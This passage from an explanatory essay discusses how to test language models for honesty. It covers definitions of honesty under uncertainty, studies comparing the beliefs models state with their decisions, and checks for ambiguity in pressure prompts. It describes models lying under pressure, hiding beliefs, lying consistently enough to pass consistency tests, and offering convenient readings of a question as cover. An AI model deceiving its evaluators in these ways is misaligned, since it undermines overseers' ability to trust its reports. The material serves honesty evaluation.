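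Friedl and colleagues need a definition of honesty for their proof. They point out that when an agent is unsure of something's value, a question about that value can mean at least four things: whether there is a value the agent believes to be the true one, how probable the agent thinks each value is (its credences), what value it expects on average, or what its best guess is. They choose the best guess, so an answer is honest if no other value seems more probable to the agent. They say each of the other three readings would need a different definition.

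Suppose someone asks an agent how many data breaches a company had last year. The agent thinks there is a 40% chance that there were none, a 30% chance that there were two and a 30% chance that there were six. It replies "none".

| What the question asks for | Reply that fits the agent's beliefs | Is "none" honest? |
|---|---|---|
| A value the agent believes | "There isn't one" | No, if believing something requires thinking it more likely than not |
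| Its credences | "40% none, 30% two, 30% six" | No |
| The expected value | 2.4 (0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 6) | No |
| Its best guess | "None" | Yes |

Under the best-guess definition, the agent can honestly answer "none" to "How many breaches were there?" and "yes" to "Were there any breaches?" It thinks there is a 60% chance of at least one breach, but zero is still the most likely single number. A test that used one question to find the belief and the other to apply pressure would record these honest answers as a lie. Both steps should use the same form of question, and it would help to specify in the question whether the answer should be a best guess or a probability.

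MASK's rule is closer to the first row. An agent that drew its replies in proportion to its credences would give the same number three times in a row only about 12% of the time, so MASK would usually record "no belief" and could not classify its answer as a lie. Under the definition Friedl and colleagues use, the same agent would be dishonest if it said "two", since it thinks "none" more likely. Which rule is better depends on the purpose. Excluding unsure agents avoids false accusations, but it also misses models that conceal a strong suspicion.

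Friedl and colleagues assume that every question refers unambiguously to one variable, in a language the agent and its developers share, and they list this assumption as a limitation. Their four questions apply to the Jungle Book question only after someone has settled which film is meant.

### Do stated beliefs account for decisions?

An honesty test also assumes that a model's neutral answer reflects something that guides its behaviour. Two studies check this assumption by comparing the probabilities a model states with the decisions it makes. Bryan Wilder worked on both, so they aren't fully independent.

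Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, gave models information about patients and asked in one conversation for the probability of a condition and in another for a diagnosis, with the option to defer. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about the patient's condition, its decision should not help predict who has the condition once that probability is known. If a model assigns a 30% chance of heart disease to every patient in two groups but diagnoses it only in the first, and the first group really does have more of it, the model was using information that its stated 30% left out.

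They tested this on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, using GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information that the stated probabilities lacked. They then trained a predictor of the true condition with and without the decision. Adding the decision reduced the predictor's error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. So the stated probabilities were incomplete, but not by much for the strongest models.

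Yamin and colleagues' second test was whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. The decisions clearly did so in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever. Yamin and colleagues warn that a model could pass both tests while deliberately misreporting, because if it lied consistently enough, its statements would still match its decisions.

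Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested each model on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts. Some asked how likely the event was, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They assumed that all 16 replies depended on a single hidden number, the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the replies and used it to predict the rest.

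This worked well for the most capable models. Given two cases with different outcomes, the predictions put them in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of the estimate from all the other replies. Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions depended more on the framing. They often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than when the same risk was described in another way.

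For clear questions, this supports tests like MASK, because a capable model's neutral answer is some evidence of how it will act. Every prompt in the study concerned the same well-defined event, such as whether a particular patient has chronic kidney disease. When a question is ambiguous, the model may interpret different prompts as being about different events. A model that knows both Jungle Book casts could say that a man certainly voiced the snake, thinking of the 1967 film, then turn down a bet on it, thinking of the 2016 film. Its beliefs about each film would be coherent, but no single probability could account for both replies.

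Smolin and Wilder's method could be adapted to test whether prompts draw out different readings of a question. They tried using two hidden numbers instead of one and found no real improvement, as one would expect when every prompt is about the same event. If a second number did improve the predictions for an ambiguous question, different readings might be the cause. There could be other causes, so the improvement would only be a reason to check the wording.

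They also had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case several times, and sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the model's reasoning. A belief measured in one conversation may therefore differ from the belief in another, even when the question is clear and nobody pressures the model. A tester should repeat the neutral question, with fresh reasoning each time, to see how much disagreement to expect from differences in reasoning alone.

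### Checks an evaluator can add

The simplest check is to ask the model, after it has answered under pressure, how it understood the question. If it replies that it took "linked to forced labor" to mean proven use of forced labour, the evaluator can ask that version in a neutral prompt and compare the answers. The evaluator has to ask because models that can recognise an ambiguity rarely mention it unprompted. But the explanation is another statement from a model suspected of lying, and the model could use a convenient reading as an excuse. Smith and colleagues note that questioning a model may be unreliable precisely when it is keeping up a lie. The explanation can therefore suggest a reading to test, but it can't establish that the model was honest.

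A second check keeps the pressure prompt unchanged. People list the possible readings of the question, and the evaluator asks the model a neutral, clarified question for each. If the model's reply under pressure doesn't match its belief on any of them, switching between the listed readings can't explain the mismatch. For example, if a model believes the poverty rate is 11.4% on one reading and 9% on the other, but says 4% under pressure, neither reading explains its reply. This check works well for numbers and names. It is often useless for yes-or-no propositions, because if the model believes "yes" on one reading and "no" on another, either reply matches one of its beliefs.

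When a question can be read in several ways, the evaluator has to repeat the whole test with the same clarification in both the neutral question and the pressure prompt. If the mismatch disappears, ambiguity is a likely cause. If it remains, a lie becomes more likely, though role-play and changed beliefs are still possible. Smith and colleagues did something similar when they asked models whether "you" would be likely to encounter a given prompt. Gemini tended to take "you" to mean any AI assistant, so they reworded the question to ask about "YOU specifically". Most of the models still found prompts that identified them as Qwen plausible in a majority of cases, so the ambiguity didn't explain the result.

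Clarifying a pressure prompt can also change the pressure. A customer who asks about findings by outside investigators sounds well informed, and a model may be less likely to lie to someone who could catch the lie. To measure this effect, the evaluator can use the control suggested earlier for rewritten questions, adding similar detail to some examples that were already clear and checking how much apparent lying decreases on those.

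Another useful test keeps the role and the background but removes the reason to lie. For example, the Apple representative's instructions could say that the company wants customers to have accurate information. If the model's answer still differs from the one it gives in a neutral setting, the role or background has probably changed its reading of the question or its belief. If the model returns to its neutral answer, the incentive probably caused the difference, although it may have done so by making one reading more convenient. This test can't remove the incentive from roles that carry one however the instructions are worded.

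An evaluator can compare the rates of apparent dishonesty on clear and ambiguous examples. Suppose people label 300 of 1,500 examples ambiguous, and a model appears to lie on 52% of those and 40% of the clear ones, for an overall rate of 42.4%. If the model's true tendency to lie is the same in both groups, ambiguity accounts for 2.4 percentage points of the overall rate, and 40% is the better estimate of that tendency.

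That assumption may well be false. Vague questions make it easier for a dishonest speaker to mislead, so real lies could be more common among them. The two groups may also differ in topic or in how much pressure the prompts apply. Matching the examples by type would help a little. The labels also need to be accurate. With a classifier that labels 77% of each group correctly, as in the earlier example, a true gap of 12 points would shrink to less than 5, which could be due to chance in a sample of 1,500 examples.

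Reading a model's activations doesn't yet solve these problems. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of which read activations, on models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The researchers had verified those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. The activation-based detectors did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, so evaluators can't rely on them to determine how the model read a question.
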